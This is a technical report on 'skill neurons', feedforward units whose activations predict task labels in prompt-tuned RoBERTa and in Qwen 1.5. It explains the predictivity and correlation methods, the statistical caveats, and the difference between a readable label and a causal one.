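# Skill neurons: feedforward neurons whose activations predict task labels in prompt-tuned and fine-tuned transformers

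## Background: feedforward neurons, soft prompts and fine-tuning

A skill neuron is a single unit in a transformer language model whose activation predicts the correct label in a classification task, such as whether a film review is favourable. Wang, Wen and colleagues coined the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022). They studied RoBERTa, a text-reading transformer from 2019, and found that on most of the tasks they tried, one or two such units predicted the label about as well as the whole model did. If a model stores a skill in a few identifiable units, researchers can look for the skill, remove it, or discard the rest of the model to save computation. Establishing that a model does this is harder than the main result suggests, mostly because it is difficult to tell exactly what an experiment measures.

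### What counts as a neuron

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward layer works on each token's vector separately:

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants called biases, and f is a fixed non-linear function. Neuron i is whatever sits at position i in the middle of this formula. It has input weights Kᵢ (row i of K), output weights Vᵢ (row i of V), and an activation:

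aᵢ = f(x·Kᵢ + b₁ᵢ)

The layer's output is the sum of all the aᵢVᵢ, plus b₂. So a neuron measures how well the token's vector lines up with Kᵢ and adds Vᵢ to the output in proportion. The bias b₁ᵢ shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond.

A neuron applies the same weights to every input and produces a new activation for each token, so a sentence of twenty tokens gives it twenty activations. Making one prediction per sentence requires choosing one token's activation or combining several.

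The skill-neuron experiments used RoBERTa-base, the smaller of RoBERTa's two sizes. According to *RoBERTa* (2019), it has 12 layers, a hidden width of 768 (the length of x) and 3,072 neurons in each feedforward layer. Each of its 36,864 neurons has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and one bias, for a total of about 57 million parameters. The configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists f as GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero.

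Some researchers in this literature use "neuron" to mean one dimension of the hidden representation x, which makes papers easy to misread. RoBERTa-base has 768 of these dimensions per layer, separate from the 3,072 feedforward neurons. Wang and colleagues chose the feedforward definition because they wanted to know how skills are spread over a model's parameters, and a dimension of x doesn't have its own weights the way a feedforward neuron does.

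### Four ways to adapt a model to a task

RoBERTa's pretraining hid some of the words in a text and adjusted the model's weights so that it could fill them in. This gave the model a general command of English but did not train it for a specific task such as classifying reviews. Several methods can adapt it to such a task, and they differ in whether they change the weights of its neurons.

| Method | What training changes | Kᵢ and Vᵢ | b₁ |
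|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Vectors added to the input | Fixed | Fixed |
| Adapters | Small new layers, layer-norm parameters, classifier | Fixed | Fixed |
| BitFit | All biases, classifier | Fixed | Trained |
| Full fine-tuning | The model's own weights, usually with a new classifier | Trained | Trained |

Prompt tuning turns classification back into filling in a blank. The experimenter puts a mask token and a soft prompt in front of the sentence. The soft prompt is a sequence of vectors the same width as word embeddings, but the vectors don't correspond to words. Each label is assigned a label word, and the model's answer is the label word with the higher probability at the masked position. Training adjusts only the soft prompt, to raise the probability of the correct label word. Wang and colleagues used 127 vectors, or 97,536 trainable numbers. They used "Negative" and "Positive"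 as the label words for every two-label task, including those about news topics, where the soft prompt had to supply an arbitrary pairing of words with labels.

The soft prompt is identical for every input, but activations at its positions still vary because self-attention mixes information from the input sentence into those positions before the feedforward layer acts on them. A neuron's activation on a prompt token can therefore carry information about the sentence.

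Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed prompt tuning for T5, a model that writes its answer out as text instead of filling a mask. They found that it matched full fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters but fell behind in smaller models. RoBERTa-base is much smaller than that. Wang and colleagues' prompt-tuned version scored 91.8% on SST-2, 85.7% on QNLI and 76.8% on MNLI, while *RoBERTa* reports 94.8%, 92.8% and 87.6% with full fine-tuning. The training sets differ somewhat, but both papers used the same public validation data for scoring. A single neuron that "matches the model" therefore matches the prompt-tuned model, which on MNLI scores more than ten points below the fully fine-tuned one.

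Full fine-tuning continues ordinary training on examples from the task. Experimenters usually add a small classifier on top of the last layer and train it together with the whole network, though they sometimes freeze parts such as the embeddings. Fine-tuning changes the neurons' own weights, so comparing the weights before and after training shows which ones changed. Grafting masks use these changes to locate a skill in weights instead of neurons.

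Adapters are new modules added to a network while the original network is left unchanged. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) adds two to each transformer layer, one after self-attention and one after the feedforward layer. Each module reduces the vector to a much smaller width, applies a non-linear function, expands it again and adds the result to the module's input. At first the module has almost no effect, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. On BERT-large, a close relative of RoBERTa, this method came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, while adding 3.6% more parameters per task. The feedforward weights stay fixed, but the adapters change the vectors that reach them.

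*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the biases and the classifier. In RoBERTa-base, the biases make up 0.09% of the parameters, and the method averaged 84.6 on GLUE, compared with 85.3 for full fine-tuning.

BitFit leaves each neuron's Kᵢ and Vᵢ unchanged, but b₁ is one of the biases it trains, so every neuron's threshold can change. Training these thresholds has a large effect. On BERT-base, which has the same dimensions as RoBERTa-base, Ben-Zaken and colleagues tested a version that trained b₁ and no other bias, or one number per feedforward neuron. It averaged 80.0, compared with 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 with the network frozen. They took results like this as support for the idea that fine-tuning mostly exposes abilities the model already has. The evidence fits that idea, although changing 36,864 thresholds at once is not a small intervention.

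### The tasks

The experiments repeatedly use seven English classification tasks. SST-2, MNLI and QNLI come from the GLUE benchmark, and their descriptions here follow *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018).

- **SST-2**: decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- **IMDB**: the same decision for reviews from the Internet Movie Database.
- **Tweet sentiment**: label a tweet positive, negative or neutral. The data come from Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*.
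- **MNLI**: given two sentences, decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither.
- **QNLI**: decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question.
- **AG News**: name the topic of a news item.
- **DBpedia**: name the category of thing that a Wikipedia abstract describes.

The skill-neuron experiments use easier versions of two topic classification datasets, AG News and DBpedia. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built AG News with four classes and DBpedia with fourteen. The skill-neuron experiments kept only business and sports from AG News, and companies and athletes from DBpedia. Random guessing therefore gets 50% on both, as it does on SST-2, IMDB and QNLI, and about 33% on the two tasks with three labels.

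### Earlier searches for meaningful units

The idea that a single unit might hold the information needed for a whole task is older than prompt tuning. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, using no sentiment labels. When they fitted a simple classifier to its 4,096 units, they found one that strongly predicted sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value also pushed the network's text towards praise or complaint. The training text was full of opinions about products, which made a sentiment unit more likely to appear.

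Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, searched systematically for units that respond to particular concepts. They collected 1,641 concepts, each represented by sentences that contain it and sentences that do not. They used each unit's highest response over a sentence to score that unit as a classifier for each concept, and called the best ones expert units. Expert units can come from the attention part of a layer as well as the feedforward part, so the term covers more than feedforward neurons. In the larger RoBERTa, seven of the 221,184 candidate units scored above 0.95 out of 1 for the typical word-sense concept.

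Some of this may be just word detection. For most concepts, the positive sentences all shared a keyword that the negative ones lacked, so a unit that responded to the keyword would qualify as an expert. The harder concepts used the same word in two senses, and the best units in the larger RoBERTa were much less reliable on these. But forcing the top 50 football units in GPT-2 to be active made it generate text about coaches and shooting, so at least some of the experts affect the output.

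The most influential account of what feedforward neurons may do in general comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They interpret Kᵢ as a key that detects a pattern in the input, and Vᵢ as a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model, collected the 25 text fragments that most activated each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often about topic.

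The evidence for the value half of the account is weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's top text fragment only about 3.5% of the time (chance is 0.0004%). Single neurons also didn't usually determine a layer's output by themselves. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any one of its neurons. The key-value description is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

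Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the same picture to facts. They gave BERT-base sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each feedforward neuron by its contribution to the correct answer:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

P is the probability of the correct answer, w is the neuron's activation at the blank, and w̄ is its normal value there. The integral adds up the effect on P as the activation rises from zero to w̄. When only one neuron varies, it equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by setting that neuron's activation to zero. Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons per fact, choosing those that scored highly across several wordings of it. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

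Some of that effect is expected, since the score already estimates what suppression will do. The comparison with a cruder method is more informative. When Dai and colleagues picked neurons by the size of their activation, suppressing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so strongly active neurons can have almost no effect on the answer.

### Four separate questions

These studies support different kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse. Skill neurons raise four questions that need separate experiments.

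- **Can the label be read from the neuron?** This only requires the activation to differ between, say, positive and negative reviews. Radford and colleagues' 92.30% is an answer of this kind.
- **Is the neuron necessary?** A set of neurons is necessary if performance falls without it. A readable neuron may fail this test, because other neurons can carry the same information.
- **Is it sufficient?** A set of neurons is sufficient if performance survives when only those neurons vary with the input. Necessary neurons can fail here, much as a car needs its spark plugs but will not run on spark plugs alone.
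- **Did tuning create it?** Prompt tuning cannot alter Kᵢ or Vᵢ, which may seem to settle the matter. It doesn't quite, because a trained soft prompt changes the vectors that reach the neuron, and a neuron with no prior connection to sentiment could start to track it once its inputs have changed.

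## Reading a task label from a single neuron

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their activations predict the task label, then added noise to the top-ranked ones to see whether performance fell. The most direct method would be to disable each neuron in turn and measure how far accuracy falls, but they ruled this out because it would take too much computation. Their SST-2 development set has 13,470 labelled examples kept out of training, so testing all 36,864 neurons on it would mean running the model about 500 million times for that task alone. Reading activations takes far less computation, since a single run on a sentence gives the activation of every neuron.

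### The predictivity score

For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train a soft prompt of 127 vectors, p₁ to p₁₂₇, on the task's training set.
2. Run every training sentence through the prompted model and average neuron N's activation on each prompt token. This is the baseline activation:

   a_bsl(N, pᵢ) = (1/|D_train|) Σ a(N, pᵢ, x), summing over the training sentences x

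3. On each development sentence, guess label 1 if the neuron's activation on pᵢ is above the baseline, and label 0 otherwise. Acc(N, pᵢ) is the share of correct guesses.
4. Allow for neurons that respond in the opposite direction:

   Pred(N, pᵢ) = max(Acc(N, pᵢ), 1 − Acc(N, pᵢ))

5. Keep the neuron's best token, repeat everything with five separately trained prompts P₁ to P₅, and average:

   Pred(N) = (1/5) Σₖ max Pred(N, p), taking the maximum over the tokens p in Pₖ

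6. Sort all the neurons by Pred(N). Those at the top are the skill neurons.

The threshold in step 3 is a mean and is not tuned to improve the score. This works well when the two labels are about equally common and the activations form two clumps, because the mean then falls between them. If one label is more common, the mean shifts towards that label's clump. Suppose 90% of sentences are positive, and a neuron's activations centre on 1 for positive sentences and on 0 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The mean is 0.9, and about a third of the positive sentences fall below it. A better threshold would classify most of these correctly, so predictivity can understate how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label.

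Step 5 is less strict because it lets the best token differ between prompts. This is reasonable, since token 40 of one soft prompt has no particular relation to token 40 of another. It also lets the direction differ, so a neuron's activation could rise for positive sentences under one prompt, fall for them under another, and still get a high average score. Wang and colleagues settled on these choices after preliminary experiments. On SST-2, scores were much lower when they averaged over the prompt tokens instead of taking the best one, or when they counted only neurons whose activation rises with the positive label. The label is evidently easier to read from some tokens than from others, and some of the best neurons are less active for positive sentences.

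### An invented example

The table below gives the activations of three imaginary neurons on one prompt token for eight film-review sentences. The sentences make up a tiny development set, and the baselines come from a separate training set.

| Sentence | Label | Neuron A (baseline 0.40) | Neuron B (baseline 0.30) | Neuron C (baseline 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | Positive | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
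| Sharp, funny and kind | Positive | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The whole cast is superb | Positive | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Not bad at all | Positive | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Dull and far too long | Negative | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| I wanted my money back | Negative | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A great cast, wasted | Negative | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The jokes fall flat | Negative | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

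Neuron A is above its baseline for the first three positive sentences and below it for three of the negative ones. It misclassifies "Not bad at all" and "A great cast, wasted", so its accuracy and predictivity on this token are both 6/8, or 0.75.

Neuron B fires less for positive sentences. The rule "above baseline means positive" is right only for "A great cast, wasted", so its accuracy is 1/8. The reversed rule is right for the other seven sentences, so B's predictivity is 0.875. B is the most predictive of the three neurons, but a search for neurons whose activations rise with the positive label would have ranked it last.

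Neuron C gets four sentences right and four wrong. Its predictivity is 0.5, the lowest value the formula allows.

The procedure then repeats this for the other 126 tokens and the other four prompts. If B's best tokens score 0.875, 0.875, 0.75, 1 and 0.875 under the five prompts, its final predictivity is their average, 0.875.

Eight sentences are far too few for real use. A neuron whose predictions are random has a 1 in 128 chance of getting all eight right or all eight wrong, and either result gives a perfect score. If its predictions are independent across 127 tokens, it has a 63% chance of a perfect score on at least one of them.

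### Tasks with three labels

One threshold can separate only two labels, so Wang and colleagues split each of the three-label tasks, MNLI and Tweet, into two subtasks with two labels each. For MNLI, one subtask separates entailment from contradiction and leaves out neutral examples, and the other separates neutral examples from the rest. For Tweet, the subtasks are positive against negative and neutral against the rest. The soft prompts still come from the original three-label task, so only the scoring of the neurons changes.

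The skill neurons for the full task come equally from the two subtasks, so a list of 100 for MNLI contains 50 from each.

The three-way accuracy comes from a logistic regression trained on the activations of the single best neuron for each of the two subtasks. The classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of the two activations plus a constant, and picks the label with the highest score. On MNLI, a plot of the two activations against each other shows three distinguishable clusters, one per label, and the classifier only has to draw straight lines between them. The three-way and two-label scores are not quite alike, because the classifier learns its weights from labelled examples, whereas the two-label scores use a plain average as the threshold.

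### How the top neurons compare with the whole model

The figures are accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over five trials.

| Task | Labels | Prompt-tuned RoBERTa | Top neuron, or top two for three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.3 |
| IMDB | 2 | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| QNLI | 2 | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 86.0 ± 0.4 |
| AG News, two topics | 2 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 |
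| DBpedia, two topics | 2 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 3 | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 74.7 ± 2.5 |
| Tweet | 3 | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 56.0 ± 3.2 |

On the five two-label tasks, the best neuron scores within 0.4 points of the model, and on four of them it scores slightly higher. This can happen because the model picks whichever label word has the higher probability, which may not be the best cutoff between the two labels, while the neuron's threshold is set from its own activations on the training data. Most of these differences are about the size of the variation between trials.

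QNLI is the most surprising of the five because no single word in the sentence determines the label. The IMDB result has a precedent in the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found. They needed labels only to select that unit and set its threshold, whereas the RoBERTa neuron's 92.0% depends on a soft prompt trained on thousands of labelled reviews.

The topic results deserve less weight because they come from reduced versions of AG News and DBpedia. Wang and colleagues argued that recognising different topics takes different skills, so they kept only the two labels that the datasets roughly share. Telling a company from an athlete is easy, and the model itself scores almost 100%. These results don't show how neurons would handle the original tasks. Separating all fourteen DBpedia topics would take at least four yes-or-no neurons.

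On MNLI the two neurons score 2.1 points below the model. This gap could be noise, since the standard deviations are about two points and there were only five trials.

The neurons perform comparably to prompt tuning on six of the seven tasks. On Tweet, the two neurons score 56.0%, fourteen points below the model, although Wang and colleagues describe the neurons' performance as comparable on all the tasks.

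The Tweet result looks even weaker when compared with always guessing the most common label. The tweets come from a research competition, and *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019) gives the labels of its 12,284 test tweets as 5,937 neutral, 3,972 negative and 2,375 positive. Always answering "neutral" would be right 48.3% of the time, which is also the score that Wang and colleagues report for neurons in a RoBERTa with random weights. The two neurons score 56.0%, which is 7.7 points above this baseline, and the prompt-tuned model scores 70.0%, which is 21.7 points above it. In the competition, 56.0% would have ranked below thirtieth for accuracy among 38 teams, while 70.0% would have beaten every entry.

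The model's own accuracy on Tweet, 70.0%, is a reasonable baseline for judging the neurons. Barbieri and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the same task and got 71.3 on the test set. They measured average recall, the share of each label's tweets that the classifier gets right, averaged over the three labels. Average recall differs from accuracy (always answering "neutral" gets an average recall of 33.3), but their result suggests that 70.0% is not far from what this model can do.

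Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. The test tweets cover new topics, and about 32% of them are negative, compared with 16% of the competition's training tweets. The prompt-tuned model coped with these changes, but a classifier that uses only two activations may be more fragile. Alternatively, RoBERTa may spread the information about neutral tweets over many neurons. Scores for the best five, twenty or a hundred neurons would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper gives only the score for the top pair.

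Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search on RoBERTa-base, with prompts of 100 tokens and five prompts per dataset. They used only two-label tasks, some of them new: detecting paraphrases, and judging whether statements about ethics are acceptable. They also found only a few highly predictive neurons per dataset, mostly in the upper layers, and the best of these largely matched the model's accuracy. (They found similar neurons in T5.)

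The new tasks are useful because RoBERTa is bad at some of them. It scored 87.1% on one paraphrase dataset but only 65.4% on an ethics dataset about justice. The top neurons were also less accurate on the tasks where the model did worse. If single neurons held a skill independently of how well the model could use it, some of them might have done much better than the model on those tasks, but none did on ordinary test data.

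### Whether the best neuron is just a lucky one

The procedure tries every neuron on every token, which gives 36,864 × 127, or about 4.7 million, candidates per prompt, and keeps the best. Some candidates would match the labels better than chance even if none had anything to do with sentiment. Because the procedure uses the same development examples to choose the neuron and to score it, this luck inflates the score.

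How much luck to expect is easy to estimate. The calculation that follows is this report's own, and Wang and colleagues do not make it. Suppose every candidate guesses at random and its errors on different examples are independent. On n examples, its accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For the 13,470 development examples of SST-2, that is 0.43 percentage points. The best of 4.7 million random scores, counting both directions, should lie about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean:

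50 + 5.3 × 0.43 ≈ 52.3%

So the search alone raises an uninformative neuron's score by about two points. Averaging over five prompts reduces this to about 1.6 points, because a neuron must then score well by chance on all five. Many candidates are also similar to each other, which leaves fewer independent chances of a high score and lowers the figure further.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weak part, and SST-2 violates it badly because most of its examples are fragments that share a source sentence with other examples. Radford and colleagues count 76,961 positive or negative labels in the underlying data but only 6,920 labelled whole sentences, or about eleven labels per sentence. A neuron that misclassifies "a gripping story" will probably also misclassify "a gripping story about grief". Treating every eleven examples as one leaves about 1,200 independent examples, and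 the same calculation then gives about 58%.

That correction is harsh, but 91.6% is still more than thirty points higher. The random split of SST-2 also puts fragments of the same sentence in both the training and development sets, which may raise the scores a little but can't explain a gap that large.

Luck can raise scores more on smaller development sets. If errors are independent, it adds about four points on IMDB's 5,000 reviews and six on the 2,000 development tweets. Uneven label frequencies can also raise the score of a neuron that barely distinguishes the labels. If a neuron's activation is extremely high on a few sentences, its mean can lie above almost all its other values, and the rule then gives nearly every sentence the same label. The neuron's accuracy is then about the share of the most common label, which may be well above 50%. These effects are too small to explain the results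 on the two-label tasks, where the top neurons score between 86.0% and 99.8%.

### What the neurons might be responding to

A neuron can predict sentiment for reasons that have little to do with a skill, so Wang and colleagues made several comparisons to narrow down the reasons.

Earlier searches measured a neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the input. On IMDB, neither method found more than a few predictive neurons, while measuring activations on soft prompt tokens found many. The comparison slightly favors the prompt method, which can choose among 127 tokens, but on 5,000 reviews that choice raises a useless neuron's score by only about two points. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open. A likely one is that a review can run to hundreds of words, so an average dilutes the few that matter and a maximum may depend on one odd word. The soft prompt,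 by contrast, is trained to help the model answer, and it may do so by gathering the relevant information in a few places.

They also considered whether the top neurons just detect emotional words. For each task's top neuron, they listed the words whose input embeddings are closest to and furthest from the neuron's weight vector, and the words on which the neuron is most and least active on average. They concluded that the words for SST-2 do not convey sentiment. This is clearly true of many of them, including the closest matches, which are word endings such as "AGES" and "ITIES". But the furthest ones include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all plausible complaints about a film. The bottom of each list matters as much as the top because the method also accepts neurons that are less active for the positive label. The words on which the IMDB neuron is least active include "goodbye",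 "bye", "farewell" and "concludes", which are related in meaning but don't convey sentiment.

Even a list with no emotional words would not rule out that the neuron depends on keywords. The predictivity score uses activations on prompt tokens, and self-attention has already carried information there from the rest of the sentence. An earlier part of the network could detect "bogus" and pass on a signal that no longer resembles the word's embedding. Sentences whose keywords usually go with the opposite label, such as "not bad at all", would make a better test.

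The label words are another possible shortcut. The prompt-tuned model answers by predicting "Positive" or "Negative", so a top neuron might only help produce one of those words. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random ones from RoBERTa's vocabulary, five times for each task, and compared the resulting neuron rankings. The average Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.87, so a neuron that was predictive with one pair of words was usually predictive with another.

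This is good evidence that the ranking as a whole does not depend on the label words, but weaker evidence about the very top of the ranking. Spearman's correlation counts every neuron equally, and skill neurons are a tiny minority. If the top 100 of RoBERTa's 36,864 neurons swapped places with 100 from the middle of the ranking, the correlation would still be above 0.99. The share of the top 100 that stays there when the label words change would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

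Wang and colleagues used the same correlation to compare neuron rankings across tasks. The rankings are clearly more alike for tasks of the same type, such as SST-2 and IMDB, than for tasks of different types. This difference grows from the bottom layer to the top, which fits earlier findings that lower layers do more general work. If the top-ranked neurons handled something general, such as recognising parts of speech, the rankings should be much the same for every task.

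This result also helps with the label-word problem, because the five two-label tasks shared the same label words. If those words drove the ranking, all five tasks would look alike.

SST-2 and IMDB are both about films, though, which could explain some of the similarity between their rankings. Ackermann and Ohmer provide a better comparison with two paraphrase datasets, one of questions from Quora and the other of sentences from news articles. These have little in common except the task, but their rankings still correlated strongly. The input format doesn't explain this correlation either, because QNLI also presents pairs of sentences and its ranking did not resemble the paraphrase ones.

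### Why a readable label may still go unused

Together, the comparisons make it likely that the top neurons carry information about the task's labels. But predictivity can't show whether RoBERTa uses that information to answer.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that by some upper layer RoBERTa has more or less decided on an answer, and that self-attention has spread this answer to the prompt tokens. The vector at one of those tokens is then

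x = y·u + r

where y is +1 or −1 according to the answer, u is the direction in which the network represents it, and r is everything else. A neuron with input weights K receives

x·K = y(u·K) + r·K

If u·K is large compared with the variation in r·K, the neuron's activation predicts the answer. If u·K is negative, the relationship between activation and answer is reversed. A layer has 3,072 neurons, so some are likely to align with u well enough for this to happen. Their activations would reflect an answer computed elsewhere in the network, and their accuracy would be close to the model's own, whether the model was good or bad at the task. Both the original experiments and the replication found this pattern, but neurons that supplied the answer themselves would also produce it.

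In RoBERTa's twelfth and last layer, the feedforward neurons' activations on prompt tokens cannot affect the answer, even though they may predict the label perfectly. RoBERTa predicts the answer at the masked position, and no self-attention follows these neurons to carry information there from the prompt tokens. The same neurons could still affect the answer through their activations at the masked position, but the predictivity score is not computed from those activations.

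*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count the objects in a picture. In the final layer, a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal values) could accurately read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' values with values from another picture did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of replacement did change the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there. Ranking neurons by predictivity could therefore include neurons that have no effect and miss some that do.

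The problem also occurs in layers other than the last, and with text as well as pictures. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained language models on tasks that either did or did not require a particular grammatical property, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is singular. Probes predicted the property about equally well in both cases, so the models had kept this information even when their task didn't require it.

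*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how large the gap can be in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chatbot. It took a probe that reads whether the model treats a statement as true or false, and split the probe's signal into smaller features of the model's activations. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those that mattered most to the model's answers. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

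These experiments used trained probes, which combine many values. A single neuron with a threshold at its mean is a much less flexible classifier, which answers the common objection that a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. The more important objection here still applies to one neuron as much as to a thousand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read.

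Researchers who work on skill neurons accept that a neuron can predict a label without the model relying on it. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that some highly predictive neurons may not be skill neurons for this reason. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method beyond classification, describes its results as correlational, and leaves the question of cause to future work.

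## Correlations between neurons and skills in generative language models

RoBERTa reads a whole sentence at once, but most current language models write text from left to right. Zhao and colleagues searched for skill neurons in one of these, the 1.8-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family of chat models. To do this, they had to move the soft prompt and define a neuron's activation differently. They also replaced predictivity with a correlation, which let them look for neurons related to any number they could assign to an example.

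### What changes in a left-to-right model

In a left-to-right model, each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. If the soft prompt came first, as it did in RoBERTa, every neuron would have the same activations on it whatever the input. Zhao and colleagues therefore put 20 soft tokens between the instruction x and the answer y. Training adjusts these tokens to minimise the average loss per answer token:

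−(1/|y|) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, p₁ … p₂₀, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

In this position, a neuron's activation on a soft token can depend on the question but not on the answer, which comes later. The model predicts the first word of its answer at p₂₀, so even last-layer activations on a soft token can affect the answer, unlike in RoBERTa.

The neurons are also built differently. Qwen 1.5 uses gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights instead of one:

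aᵢ = (uᵢ·h) × SiLU(gᵢ·h), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the token's vector, uᵢ holds the ordinary input weights and gᵢ holds the gate weights. SiLU is much like RoBERTa's GELU, so a strongly negative gate value makes the activation nearly zero. With a gate value of 3, input values of 2 and −2 give activations of about 5.7 and −5.7. Such a neuron can either add its output weights to the token's vector or subtract them, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

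A low activation therefore no longer means that a neuron is inactive. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 5 for half of the questions about space, near −5 for the other half, and near 0 for all other questions. The absolute value of the activation identifies the topic perfectly, but the activation's correlation with the topic is zero, and predicting the topic from whether the activation is above its mean is no better than guessing.

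### Correlation in place of accuracy

After training the soft prompt, the experimenter chooses a measure that gives each validation example a number. This can be the label, the model's confidence or the loss, though none of the three experiments uses confidence. The experimenter then computes the Pearson correlation between this measure and each neuron's activation on each soft token. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Each neuron's score is its highest correlation across the 20 tokens, and neurons are ranked by the absolute value of that score. Finally, the experimenter reads the examples on which a top-ranked neuron is most or least active and looks for what they have in common.

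Taken literally, the formula is flawed because it picks the highest signed correlation before taking absolute values. A neuron with correlations of −0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another would score only 0.1. Wang and colleagues included neurons that respond in the opposite direction, and Zhao and colleagues may have done so too in their code.

They call their method a strict generalisation of the 2022 one. For a two-label task, they set the measure to 1 for one label and 0 for the other, and the correlation becomes

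r = (m₁ − m₀)√(q(1 − q)) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the neuron's mean activations for the two labels, q is the share of examples with label 1, and s is the standard deviation of all the activations. If the labels are equally common and the activations form two bell curves of equal width, both r and thresholded accuracy depend only on how far apart the curves are. The two methods then rank neurons identically, apart from the 2022 method's averaging over five prompts. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%, and 0.83 to about 93%.

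The rankings can differ when the activations have outliers. For example, suppose half of 100 sentences are positive, and a neuron's activation is 0 for every negative sentence and 1 for every positive one, except for a single positive sentence where it is 30. Using its mean activation of 0.79 as the threshold classifies every sentence correctly, but its correlation with the label is only 0.27. A neuron with bell-curve activations and 90% accuracy has a correlation of 0.79, so it would rank far higher by correlation.

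### Two experiments with labels

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write question-and-answer pairs that used either spatial reasoning or metaphor. The tenth-best neuron's activations correlated at 0.83 with the type of pair, and the best neuron's activations formed two clearly different distributions.

This shows that the neuron distinguishes the two kinds of question, an easier task than reasoning about space. Questions about balls and boxes use different words from requests for a metaphor, and the model has not begun its answer when the neuron responds. The sample pair that Zhao and colleagues print also contains faulty spatial reasoning, since it puts a ball to the right of a box that stands on a table and concludes that the ball is to the right of the table.

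The second experiment used HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that judge entailment by three superficial patterns. One is lexical overlap, where a model may assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "the judge thanked the lawyer", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second. The measure was whether an example belonged to the lexical-overlap group.

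Here the tenth-best correlation was only 0.43. This could be due to chance, depending on the number of validation examples, which Zhao and colleagues don't give. The model has over 100,000 feedforward neurons, so with 20 soft tokens the search covers more than two million neuron-token pairs. If these were independent and unrelated to the label, the tenth-best correlation would be about 0.43 with 100 examples, but only about 0.15 with 1,000.

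Even a reliable correlation with the label would not show that lexical overlap misleads the model. The label records which pattern an example was written to test, and HANS includes examples where following the pattern gives the right answer. The neuron may respond to the grammar of those sentences instead.

### A neuron that exposed a shortcut

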